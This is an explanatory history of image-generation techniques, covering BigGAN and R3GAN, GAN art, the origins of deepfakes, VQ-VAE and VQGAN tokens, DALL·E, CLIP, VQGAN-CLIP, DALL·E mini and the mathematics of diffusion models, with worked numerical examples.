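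*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN, a single model meant to cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Both networks receive each image's category during training, so the user can later choose what to generate, such as a breed of dog. BigGAN improved on the previous best model largely through scale, with about twice as many weights and batches of 2,048 images, eight times the earlier size. Training used 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, far more hardware than StyleGAN needed.

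BigGAN lowered the best FID at 128 by 128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4. It scored 8.1 at 256 pixels and 11.5 at 512. Two years earlier, Goodfellow's tutorial had shown ImageNet GANs producing animals with the wrong number of body parts, including a cow standing on two legs and four at once.

BigGAN also popularised the truncation trick, which trades variety for quality after training. The program draws each number in the latent code from the standard bell curve as usual, but redraws any number further from zero than a chosen threshold until it falls within the limit. At a threshold of 0.5, about 62% of the initial draws are rejected. The remaining codes lie near the centre, where the generator was trained most, so the pictures are better but more alike. StyleGAN does something similar by moving w towards its average, and moving it all the way gives the same average face every time. The sample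 sheets in the StyleGAN paper use truncation, so they look better than its typical output, but the paper's FIDs were calculated without it.

Scale made BigGAN less stable. Its training eventually collapsed, so Brock and colleagues used weights saved shortly beforehand. They could prevent the collapse by penalising the discriminator's gradients, but at the usual strength this penalty cut the Inception Score, an older measure of image quality, by 45%. The discriminator had also memorised its training data. It classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of real images it had not seen, which is no better than guessing.

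In 2016, Scott Reed and colleagues trained a GAN to generate images from written captions, which can describe a picture far more fully than a choice from 1,000 labels. A text encoder turned each caption into a list of numbers that both networks took as input. During training, the discriminator also had to reject real photographs paired with the wrong captions, so the generator couldn't succeed by ignoring the text.

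The text-to-image GANs of 2016 worked for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels when the subject was always a bird or always a flower. Given a caption describing a flower with "thin white petals and a round yellow stamen", the model drew one. On the varied COCO photographs that alignDRAW had also used, the scenes seldom made sense on close inspection. Goodfellow adds that GANs gave little variety for a single caption, although a later model, StackGAN, did better. A bird has much the same parts in every photograph, so a caption mainly has to specify their colours and shapes. For a street or a kitchen, the model must also select and arrange the objects, which the 2016 models could not do reliably.

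### Was the instability avoidable?

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that GANs don't have to be hard to train. They blame the standard loss, and the many tricks that researchers added to make it work. Their own model, R3GAN, uses a loss that compares the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one:

average over pairs of f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

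Here D is an unrestricted score. The ordinary loss only trains the discriminator to separate real from generated pictures with a single boundary. The generator can therefore push all its pictures just across that boundary in one place, which is mode collapse. Comparing real and generated pictures in pairs maintains a boundary near every real image, so the generator no longer benefits from leaving out some kinds of picture.

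Training with this loss alone doesn't always converge, so R3GAN adds two penalties on how steeply the discriminator's score changes as an image changes, one on real images and one on generated images. When the generator is perfect, the discriminator's score has to be flat, because any slope would push the generator away from the right answer. The team proved that with either penalty, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

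In practice, training needed both penalties. Huang and colleagues tested a small network on pictures that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With only the penalty on real images, as StyleGAN had used, training soon failed under either loss. With both penalties, the network produced 693 of the combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the paired loss.

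They then rebuilt StyleGAN2 for FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels. Removing its special features raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46 after a short training run. The new loss alone brought this down only to 11.65, and a more modern network design then reduced it to 7.05. They therefore argue that the loss helped mainly by making training stable enough to use a better network, rather than by improving the pictures directly. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. A latent diffusion model scored 4.98 with 200 network passes per image.

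The result is good evidence that some of the old difficulties were avoidable, at least for small models, but it is weaker evidence about large ones. BigGAN collapsed at scale with settings that had been stable in smaller models, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 pixels or on large text-to-image tasks. R3GAN also lacks StyleGAN's controls.

Some other GANs have very low FIDs on ImageNet, but several of the leading models, unlike R3GAN, use a discriminator that contains a network already trained to classify ImageNet. FID relies on a similar network, so this can improve the score without making the pictures look better to people.

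R3GAN has been used in fields with little data. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) describes a medical team that chose it to generate images of embryos. Discriminators are also used to train diffusion models to work in fewer steps.

### Artists, sliders and random faces

DCGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN came from industry researchers, but the code for all three was public, as were weights for StyleGAN and BigGAN. Someone with programming skills and one good GPU could generate pictures from the released weights or train a smaller model on their own images. Artists were among the first to do so. Anna Ridler photographed and labelled thousands of tulips to train a GAN, and Helena Sarin used her own drawings and photographs. For them, choosing the training images was a large part of the work, and the distortions that researchers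 wanted to remove were often part of the appeal.

Other artists started from shared code. Robbie Barrat, a teenager in the United States, adapted a public version of DCGAN to paintings and posted the code and trained weights online. Obvious, a three-person group in Paris, used this code to make *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of an invented gentleman. Christie's sold it in New York in October 2018 for $432,500. The print carries the formula for V from the 2014 paper in place of a signature.

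Barrat objected that Obvious had relied heavily on his work and received the money and attention. Obvious acknowledged borrowing the code but said it had trained the model itself. Barrat had released the code for others to use, so the argument was mainly about credit, which was hard to divide because the portrait also depended on Goodfellow's method, the DCGAN design, Barrat's adaptation and the painters whose work was in the training set.

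Websites let people who couldn't program make images with GANs. Joel Simon launched Ganbreeder in 2018 using BigGAN's public weights, and it later became Artbreeder. Users could cross two pictures by mixing their latent codes, or move sliders to change features such as a face's age or expression. They needed only a browser, and could start from pictures other users had made. But they were limited to images the model could already generate, and could not type a description of something new.

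In February 2019, the software engineer Phillip Wang launched This Person Does Not Exist, a website that used StyleGAN to generate faces. It showed a new invented face each time a visitor reloaded the page, but visitors could not control what the face looked like. The site was cheap to run because each image took only one pass through the network, and it gave many people their first look at a convincing generated photograph. Anyone could save a face and use it, including as the profile picture of a fake account.

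### Deepfakes and plain autoencoders

The early face-swapping videos mostly came from plain autoencoders, though people often associate deepfakes with GANs. The name "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" and in late 2017 posted pornographic videos that used famous actresses' faces without their consent.

The method used one encoder and two decoders to put person B's face on person A's body. The encoder learned from photographs of both people, while one decoder learned to rebuild only A's face and the other only B's. Because the decoders shared an encoder, its codes came to describe what the two sets of photographs had in common, such as expression, head position and lighting. The program then encoded A's face in each frame and passed the code to B's decoder, which drew B's face with A's expression. The method used no random code, so it couldn't invent a new person.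 It also needed many pictures of both people.

In January 2018 a desktop program called FakeApp let people swap faces in videos without writing code, though it still needed a suitable graphics card and hours of training. Reddit closed the main forum the following month, but people kept sharing the software. Some later face-swapping programs added a discriminator to sharpen the result, which made them partly GANs. The women in the videos could do little to stop either kind of program, because both ran on other people's computers and needed only photographs that were already public.

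## Transformers and CLIP: pictures from a written description

In January 2021 OpenAI announced two neural networks, DALL·E and CLIP. DALL·E makes a picture from a caption, and CLIP measures how well a caption and a picture match. Most people who used image generators at the time chose a category from a list, moved a slider or got a random face. The text-to-image GANs of 2016 accepted captions, but they worked well only for narrow subjects such as birds and flowers. DALL·E and CLIP made it possible to control the picture with a sentence describing almost anything.

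DALL·E treats a picture as the continuation of its caption. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. If a picture is also represented as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, the same kind of network can take the caption as input and generate the picture's tokens after it.

### Turning an image into tokens

Pixels make poor tokens because an image has so many of them. In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) timed a model that built a face directly from pixel colours. The model took 7,258 seconds, about two hours, on one graphics card.

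An autoencoder can shorten the sequence, but the codes of an ordinary VAE can take any value, so they don't form a fixed list. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, solved this at the AI company DeepMind with the VQ-VAE, short for vector-quantised variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, which are short lists of numbers, each describing one patch. The program then compares each vector, z, with a learned codebook of K entries, e₁ to e_K, and replaces it with the nearest:

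token = the number k for which ‖z − e_k‖ is smallest

Suppose the codebook has only three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the encoder's output for a patch is (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 3.53, so the second entry is nearest. The patch becomes token 2, and the decoder receives (1, 0).

This replacement blocks the gradients that the encoder needs for training. A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The VQ-VAE gets round this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened. The full loss has three terms:

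loss = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg(e_k)‖²

The notation sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant, so the second term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output and the third keeps the encoder's output close to that entry. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.

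The VQ-VAE also avoids posterior collapse, in which a VAE's codes stop carrying information. The encoder picks one of K codebook entries with certainty, and during training the prior gives each entry the same probability. The KL term is therefore always log K, and the encoder can't lower it by making the codes less informative.

For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, the team used a grid of 32 by 32 tokens and a codebook of 512 entries. Each token takes 9 bits, so an image shrinks from 393,216 bits to 9,216, a factor of almost 43. The rebuilt pictures looked slightly blurrier than the originals. To make new pictures, the team trained an autoregressive model called a PixelCNN to produce grids of tokens, which the decoder turned into pixels.

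The remaining blur came from the squared error, and the VQ-VAE paper suggested a GAN loss as a future remedy. Three years later, Esser and colleagues at Heidelberg University added one in a model called VQGAN. A discriminator learns to tell patches of real images from patches of rebuilt ones, so the decoder has to produce sharp, plausible texture. Esser's team also replaced the squared error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in the original and rebuilt images.

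A decoder that can supply texture needs fewer tokens. VQGAN usually represented a 256-by-256-pixel image with 256 tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel square. Its rebuilt images were also much sharper than those from DALL·E's autoencoder when both used 1,024 tokens and a codebook of 8,192 entries. VQGAN's had an FID of 1.49 against the ImageNet originals, while those from DALL·E's autoencoder, which used neither of the new losses, had an FID of 32.01.

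### Predicting the next token

A transformer is a neural network that lets every item in a sequence draw on information from other items, however far apart they are. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much weight each of them gets, and then averages their values with those weights:

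attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token for the left side of a face can therefore depend directly on one for the right side, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 1,024 tokens needs about a million in each layer, and one of 196,608 pixel values would need almost 39 billion.

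If s₁ to s_n are the image tokens and c is the caption, the model computes the probability of a whole picture as a product:

p(s₁, …, s_n | c) = p(s₁ | c) × p(s₂ | s₁, c) × … × p(s_n | s₁, …, s_(n−1), c)

Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the next token in each real image. The network can process all positions at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens. Generation is slower because the program has to sample each token before it can compute the probabilities for the next.

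This procedure also avoids the averaging that blurs a VAE's pictures. If a patch is black in half of the matching images and white in the other half, the transformer can give the codes for black and white a probability of 50% each. The program then picks one at random, and the transformer can base its predictions for later tokens on that choice.

Even with good tokens, transformers still trailed GANs on some tasks. On FFHQ faces at 256 by 256 pixels, Esser and colleagues reported an FID of 9.6 for their model and 3.8 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better). But their model was more versatile. The same design could work from a category, a depth map or a rough layout of a landscape, because any of these could go at the start of the sequence, where DALL·E later put a caption.

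### DALL·E

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) built DALL·E in two stages. They first trained an autoencoder, similar to a VQ-VAE, to encode a 256-by-256-pixel image as a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes. The resulting sequence of 1,024 tokens is 192 times shorter than the list of pixel values. They then put up to 256 text tokens before the image tokens and trained a transformer to predict the combined sequence, giving the image tokens seven-eighths of the weight in the loss.

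DALL·E's transformer had 12 billion weights and learned from 250 million captioned images from the internet. AlignDRAW, the VAE that had drawn tiny pictures from captions in 2015, had learned from about 83,000. The team trained DALL·E's transformer on 1,024 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The weights alone filled 24 gigabytes, and each GPU had only 16, so the team had to split them between GPUs. Training took 430,000 updates, each using 1,024 image-caption pairs, which is less than two passes through the data.

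To make a picture, the program reads the caption, generates 1,024 image tokens one after another and passes them to the decoder. For most of the published samples, the team generated 512 candidates per caption, which took more than half a million token predictions, and used CLIP to rank them. Measured quality rose clearly up to 32 candidates and only slowly after that.

DALL·E's best-known prompt was "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". KTVZ, an American television station, described the resulting armchairs as looking like halved avocados, with a pillow in place of the stone. Few such chairs can have been in the training data, so DALL·E probably combined what it had learned about two unrelated objects. It could also supply details that a caption only implied. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) gives the example of a capybara in a field at sunrise, which may need a shadow that the caption doesn't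 mention.

Some of DALL·E's abilities surprised its developers. When they gave it the tokens for the top part of an image, which showed a cat, and asked for the same cat as a sketch below, it could sometimes draw the sketch, even though they hadn't trained it specifically for this task.

Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL·E with DF-GAN, a recent text-to-image GAN, on 1,000 captions from the COCO dataset of photographs. Five people judged each pair of pictures. The majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic for 90% of the captions and a better match to the caption for 93%. The result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on COCO captions and DALL·E had not. But CLIP had selected DALL·E's picture from many candidates, so the comparison tested the selection as well as the transformer.

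A caption was easy to write, but it controlled the picture less precisely than a slider did. DALL·E often attached a property to the wrong object. Given a caption about a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. OpenAI found that the model confused objects' colours more often when the caption included more objects. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning could turn a success into a failure.

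DALL·E was also weak on fine detail. Its autoencoder lost details such as fur texture, thin lines and the writing on a shop front before the transformer was involved. On COCO, DALL·E's FID was within 2 points of the best earlier model. When the team slightly blurred both the real and the generated images, DALL·E led by about 6 points, which suggests its large shapes were better than its details. On a dataset of birds, however, it was nearly 40 points behind the best specialised model.

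Google later tested how much of this a larger model could fix. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of a model called Parti, ranging from 350 million to 20 billion weights. Parti also used 1,024 image tokens and 8,192 codes, but it had an improved VQGAN, plus a separate network to read the caption and another to enlarge the finished picture to as much as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

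Parti's pictures consistently improved and matched the prompt more closely as the model grew. The largest version had an FID of 7.23 on COCO without training on it, a record that put it ahead of diffusion models such as DALL·E 2. It could also follow a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* that never named the painting. Many of DALL·E's faults were therefore avoidable in a model that used tokens, but Parti differed from DALL·E in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from size alone. Google did not release Parti's weights.

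Generation remained slow. Shirvani notes that producing the tokens for one image can take 30 seconds on a GPU. MaskGIT, another Google model, reduced the number of passes by filling in many tokens at once. Diffusion models soon replaced most of these methods, and token-by-token generation reached a mass audience only in 2025, in ChatGPT.

### How CLIP connects words and pictures

OpenAI never published the weights of DALL·E's transformer, but it released CLIP's weights and code on the day it announced CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP as a network for recognising objects without a hand-labelled set of examples for each category, rather than for making pictures.

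CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors with the same number of dimensions. CLIP measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes the vector of an image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions.

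Suppose a batch contains three photographs with their captions, and the untidy early stages of training have produced these similarities:

| | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" | "a sleeping cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the bus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. To get probabilities, we multiply the similarities by a scale factor, here 10, and apply softmax to each row. For the bus photo, the scores are 3, 1 and 1, so the probability of the correct caption is e³ / (e³ + e + e), or about 0.79. For the soup photo it is 0.84. For the cat photo it is only 0.42, because "a red bus" matches the photo as well as the correct caption does.

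The loss for each row is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct caption, which gives 0.24, 0.17 and 0.86, or 0.42 on average. The same calculation for the columns, which match each caption to a photograph, gives an average of 0.38. The contrastive loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.40. Random guessing would give ln 3, or about 1.10. The largest errors produce the strongest corrections, so the next update mainly moves the cat photo towards its own caption and away from the bus caption.

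CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch has more than a billion possible combinations of image and text, nearly all of them wrong, so the encoders have to pick up details such as the breed of a dog or the style of a painting to find the right ones. Training also adjusts the scale factor, which starts at about 14. The largest version of one of CLIP's two designs took 12 days to train on 256 V100 GPUs.

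Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a network to write each image's caption, which is harder because many captions could suit the same image. Switching to a model that only predicted which words would occur in the caption tripled the efficiency of learning, and the contrastive loss then quadrupled it.

Once trained, CLIP chose the correct category out of 1,000 for 76.2% of ImageNet photographs, without having used any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. It was poor at counting objects, so image generators can't reliably use its scores to select a picture with four apples instead of five.

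### Steering a GAN with a sentence

CLIP can score how well a picture matches a caption, but it can't generate pictures. Because it is a neural network, a computer can work backwards through it to find how each pixel should change to improve the match. A GAN's discriminator provides the same kind of signal about realism during training. Programmers realised that they could take a generator somebody else had trained and use CLIP's signal to search for a picture that matched a caption.

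People were using CLIP to guide image generators within a day of its release, according to Snell's *Alien Dreams* (2021), a history of the resulting art scene. A couple of weeks later, Ryan Murdock, who posted as @advadnoun, published The Big Sleep, a notebook that combined CLIP with BigGAN. In April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson, known online as @RiversHaveWings, began using VQGAN instead.

Crowson's version became better known. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) credit Murdock with developing a very similar technique at the same time and mention that he declined an invitation to co-author the paper.

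The VQGAN method starts from an image of random pixels and its latent code. VQGAN's decoder turns the code into a picture, and the program makes many copies of it, each randomly cropped, tilted, recoloured or otherwise altered. CLIP's image encoder converts every copy into a vector, and the program averages their distances from the vector for the prompt. It then works back through CLIP and the decoder to find a change to the code that reduces the average distance, and makes that change without altering either network's weights. Crowson and colleagues repeated this 400 times for each picture.

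The signal from a single view is noisy, so the method averages it over the altered copies. Small changes leave the subject roughly the same, so averaging keeps the useful part of the signal. The team also penalized large values in the code, because the pictures otherwise tended to contain patches of unwanted texture. To edit an existing picture, a user could start from it instead of random pixels and describe the change in words.

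Because every picture required its own search, the method was slow. Crowson and colleagues timed it against minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL·E with 1.3 billion weights, and a reduced public version of GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI:

| GPU | VQGAN-CLIP | minDALL-E | GLIDE (reduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA K80 | 935 seconds | 216 seconds | 96 seconds |
| NVIDIA P100 | 654 seconds | 60 seconds | 19 seconds |
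| NVIDIA V100 | 188 seconds | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |

On an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, VQGAN-CLIP took just under four minutes to make a picture. It needed less than 11 gigabytes of memory, so it also ran on the K80s available to free users of Google's Colab, where a picture took more than 15 minutes. The paper gives a time of less than three minutes in Colab, but in its own tests even the V100 took slightly longer.

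Although its search was slow, VQGAN-CLIP still made sense for a hobbyist because it needed no training beyond what OpenAI and the Heidelberg group had already done. Training minDALL-E had taken 792 hours of V100 time, so it used less computation overall than VQGAN-CLIP only after someone had made roughly 16,000 pictures.

Snell described The Big Sleep's pictures as abstract and painterly, and those from VQGAN and CLIP as more like sculpture, with surfaces that looked like a real material. Scenes were often consistent in mood and colour, while individual objects merged or appeared several times. Snell considered the results less precise than DALL·E's published samples but liked their alien quality.

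Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched their prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, minDALL-E 2.7 and the better of two GLIDE settings 3.3. The test used only 12 prompts, which the team had chosen from experience with such models, and OpenAI had refused them access to the full DALL·E and GLIDE. The results are reasonable evidence that VQGAN-CLIP followed prompts well for its size, especially for artistic styles, but they don't show that it was better than DALL·E.

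Users soon found that the wording of a prompt could change the picture as much as a new model could. A member of an online chat run by EleutherAI, an open research group, discovered that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made pictures look more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP's training data probably included many polished game images with that phrase in their captions. "Trending on artstation", which refers to a website for professional illustrators, had a similar effect. People copied such phrases from each other and tried one prompt after another, a practice that Snell calls "prompt programming". Some also stopped the search halfway, painted over parts of the picture and then let the search continue.

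Most of these users worked in notebooks, and many did not think of themselves as programmers. They had to open a link, type a prompt and run the cells of code in order. Websites and apps such as NightCafe and Wombo then removed the need to run code. Crowson and colleagues counted more than a dozen commercial apps built on their method, with over 10 million uses in total. Established artists also took up CLIP. Right Click Save's *CLIP Art and the New Aesthetics of AI* reports that Botto, an image-making program by Mario Klingemann that responds to community votes, brought in $1 million within weeks.

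### DALL·E mini

Other programmers tried to rebuild DALL·E itself. In BBC Science Focus's *Dall-E mini*, Boris Dayma, a machine learning consultant in the United States, said he had found OpenAI's paper too complicated to understand at first. In July 2021 he joined a competition run by Google and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and led a team that won it with a small model called DALL·E mini. *DALL·E mini*, by Dayma, Patil and colleagues, describes a successful picture of an avocado armchair as a big milestone.

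Dayma and colleagues saved most of the cost by starting with networks that others had already trained. A public VQGAN represented each picture as 256 tokens, compared with DALL·E's 1,024. BART, a transformer originally built as a language model, predicted those tokens from the caption. They reported that the resulting model had about 440 million weights, one twenty-seventh as many as DALL·E.

The first version of DALL·E mini learned from 15 million captioned images in three days, on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the team's report, estimates that this run would have cost less than $200 at rental prices. An archived copy, *DALL·E mini*, adds about $1,000 for experiments, although the team got the hardware free. It also acknowledges that the original DALL·E made much better pictures.

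Dayma kept improving the model for almost a year and trained a larger version on 128 TPU chips. In early June 2022 the website suddenly became popular. It produced around 50,000 images a day. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* gives Darth Vader ice fishing as a typical request. For each prompt, the site generated several candidates and showed the nine that CLIP ranked highest.

Its pictures were small and smudged, and faces came out worst. Dayma blamed the short sequence of tokens for errors throughout the pictures, and thought people notice a misplaced eye more than a misshapen tree. The smudges hardly mattered for jokes, which needed only a recognisable celebrity or cartoon character in an absurd situation.

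DALL·E mini was free and open to everyone, while OpenAI was admitting people to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list. Visitors needed no GPU, notebook or programming skill. The site didn't filter prompts, so people could ask for racist or violent scenes, although Dayma had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data. OpenAI asked for the name to be changed, and the site became Craiyon. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon*, Dayma planned to pay for the site with advertising and premium offers.

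## Diffusion models: turning noise into a picture step by step

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, developers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to estimate the noise they added. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method a year after the first GAN. It drew little attention until 2020, but by 2022 it was the dominant way to generate images.

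### An idea from physics

A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until the water is evenly grey. Nobody can undo this in one move, but over a very short time each particle shifts only slightly, and a slight shift is much easier to reverse. Sohl-Dickstein's team applied this idea from statistical physics to images. Their program gradually destroyed a picture by adding random noise in many small steps, and a network learned to reverse each step. This works because when a step adds a small enough amount of bell-curve noise, its reversal also follows a bell curve, so the network only has to learn that curve's centre and width.

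The team trained models on handwritten digits, the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, pictures of tree bark and artificial images of overlapping circles. One model filled a blank 100-by-100-pixel square in a photograph of bark and continued a crack into the gap. On the rough estimate of log probability that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, where higher is better, the diffusion model scored 317 bits on the digits and their GAN scored 325.

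These results probably explain much of the neglect. Diffusion roughly matched its rivals on small images, and the 2015 paper judged it mainly by log probability, which is a poor measure of how good a picture looks. Diffusion also needed many passes through a network to make an image, while a GAN needed one. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) described the method as hard to scale and said that it and similar methods tended to produce blurry samples. The code was public, but researchers had little reason to switch, because in those years GANs went from producing smudged digits to producing sharp faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

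### Adding the noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that diffusion could make high-quality pictures, which to their knowledge no one had demonstrated before. Their model is usually known as DDPM.

They scaled every pixel value to lie between −1 and 1 and added noise in 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the picture slightly and adds fresh noise from the standard bell curve:

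x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × noise

The number β_t sets how much noise step t adds, and it rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Shrinking the picture's pixel values as each step adds noise keeps the overall spread of values about the same, so the network always receives inputs of a similar scale.

The steps can be combined. After two of them, the original picture x_0 has been multiplied by √(1 − β₁) and then by √(1 − β₂). The variances of the two doses of noise add up to 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂), and the sum of two bell-curve draws is another bell-curve draw. The same pattern holds for any number of steps, which gives the formula that diffusion training relies on:

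x_t = √a × x_0 + √(1 − a) × e

Here e is a single draw of standard noise, and a, the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, is the share of the variance that still comes from the picture. A program can therefore jump straight to any noise level without simulating the earlier steps. With Ho and colleagues' settings, a falls to 0.25 after roughly 370 steps and to about 0.00004 after 1,000, when practically nothing of the picture remains.

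### Training the network

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a real image x_0 and pick a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random.
2. Draw noise e and mix it with the image to get x_t.
3. Give x_t and t to the network, which returns an estimate of the noise, ê.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between e and ê.

The loss is simply the average of ‖e − ê(x_t, t)‖² over images, steps and noise.

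We can follow one pixel through this. Suppose its value is x_0 = 0.8, which is fairly bright, the noise level is a = 0.25, and the noise happens to be e = −0.5. Then x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5), or about −0.03, a mid-grey. If the network estimates the noise perfectly, rearranging the formula recovers the original value:

x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a) × ê) / √a = (−0.033 + 0.433) / 0.5 = 0.8

If it estimates −0.4 instead of −0.5, the same calculation gives 0.63, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the pixel. The error is multiplied by √((1 − a)/a), which is only 0.1 when a = 0.99 but nearly 160 at the last step. This is why a program can't turn pure noise into a picture by estimating all the noise at once and subtracting it.

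The loss comes from the same kind of lower bound used to train a variational autoencoder, with the fixed noising process in place of the encoder. The full bound weights each noise level differently, and Ho and colleagues got much better pictures by dropping those weights. The FID on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. They explained that the simpler loss puts less emphasis on nearly clean images, where the task is easy, and more on harder ones.

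The network is a U-Net, a stack of convolutional layers that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Direct connections between layers of equal size preserve fine detail. One set of weights handles all 1,000 noise levels. The version for CIFAR-10 had 35.7 million weights, and the usual version for images of 256 by 256 pixels had 114 million.

### The sampling loop

To make a new picture, the program fills every pixel with standard noise, calls the result x_1000, and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program computes

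x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t × ê / √(1 − a)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t × z

where z is fresh noise and σ_t can be √β_t. The program leaves out the fresh noise at the last step.

For the pixel above, at roughly step 370, β_t is about 0.0074. Even with a perfect noise estimate, the correction moves the pixel only from −0.033 to −0.029, and the fresh noise then shifts it by a typical 0.09 in either direction. A single step therefore makes almost no progress, but over many steps the small corrections all push towards a plausible picture while the random shifts largely cancel out.

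Diffusion models use squared error, which made the pictures of early VAEs blurry, but they can still produce sharp pictures because they work in many small steps. At high noise levels, the network's implied guess at the finished picture is a blurred average of the many images that could lie behind the same static. The program moves only slightly towards that guess before the network makes a new one. As the random draws gradually commit the image to one possibility, fewer real pictures remain compatible with it, and their average becomes sharper.

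Ho and colleagues showed that large shapes appeared first and details last. In one test, they stopped the process partway through a face and finished it several times with different random draws. Runs that split at the very start produced faces with little in common, but runs that split at step 750, where by the formula only about 0.3% of the variance comes from a picture, produced faces that shared features such as hair colour, pose and expression.

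DDPM's scores were good but uneven. It scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than a StyleGAN2 variant's 3.26. On bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels, its larger version scored 4.90, between Progressive GAN (8.34) and StyleGAN (2.65). On cats, DDPM scored 19.75, far worse than StyleGAN's 8.53. It also did worse in bits per dimension, a measure on which the deep VAEs of 2020 did well, needing up to 3.75 for CIFAR-10 against 2.87 for Child's VDVAE. The pictures looked no worse for this, because more than half of DDPM's bits described differences too small to see.

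### The slope of a probability

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford had reached nearly the same procedure a year earlier by a different route. They trained a network to estimate the score of an image, which here means the direction of change in the pixels that increases the image's probability fastest. If probability is pictured as the height of a landscape, the score points uphill, and a program that keeps moving uphill, with some random wandering, ends up among likely images.

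The score can be computed without the total over all possible images that makes probabilities hard to compute. If the probability is p(x) = f(x)/Z, where Z is that total, then log p(x) = log f(x) − log Z. The score is the slope of log p(x) as the image x changes, and log Z is the same for every image, so it adds nothing to the score.

Real images, however, occupy a tiny part of the landscape, and almost everywhere else there are no examples to show which way is up. A second problem arises when the images form separate groups. Song and Ermon illustrated it with two clusters of points, one holding a fifth of the data and the other four-fifths. The slope inside a cluster doesn't depend on how many points the cluster holds, so their basic sampler produced the two clusters in the wrong proportions even with perfect scores.

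They addressed both problems by adding noise to the examples. Heavy noise spreads the examples over the whole landscape and makes the clusters overlap, so every point has a usable slope. They trained one network on ten noise levels and sampled by taking 100 steps at each level, from the strongest to the weakest. When they used only the weakest level, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

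Estimating the noise and estimating the score are the same task. For a known original, the noisy values follow a bell curve around √a × x_0, and the slope of the logarithm of that curve is −e/√(1 − a). The network isn't given the original and learns the average noise for each x_t, so −ê/√(1 − a) estimates the score of the noisy images. Removing noise therefore moves an image toward higher probability. For the example pixel, the slope is 0.5/0.866, or about 0.58. It is positive, so the pixel should become brighter, which is correct if the true value is 0.8.

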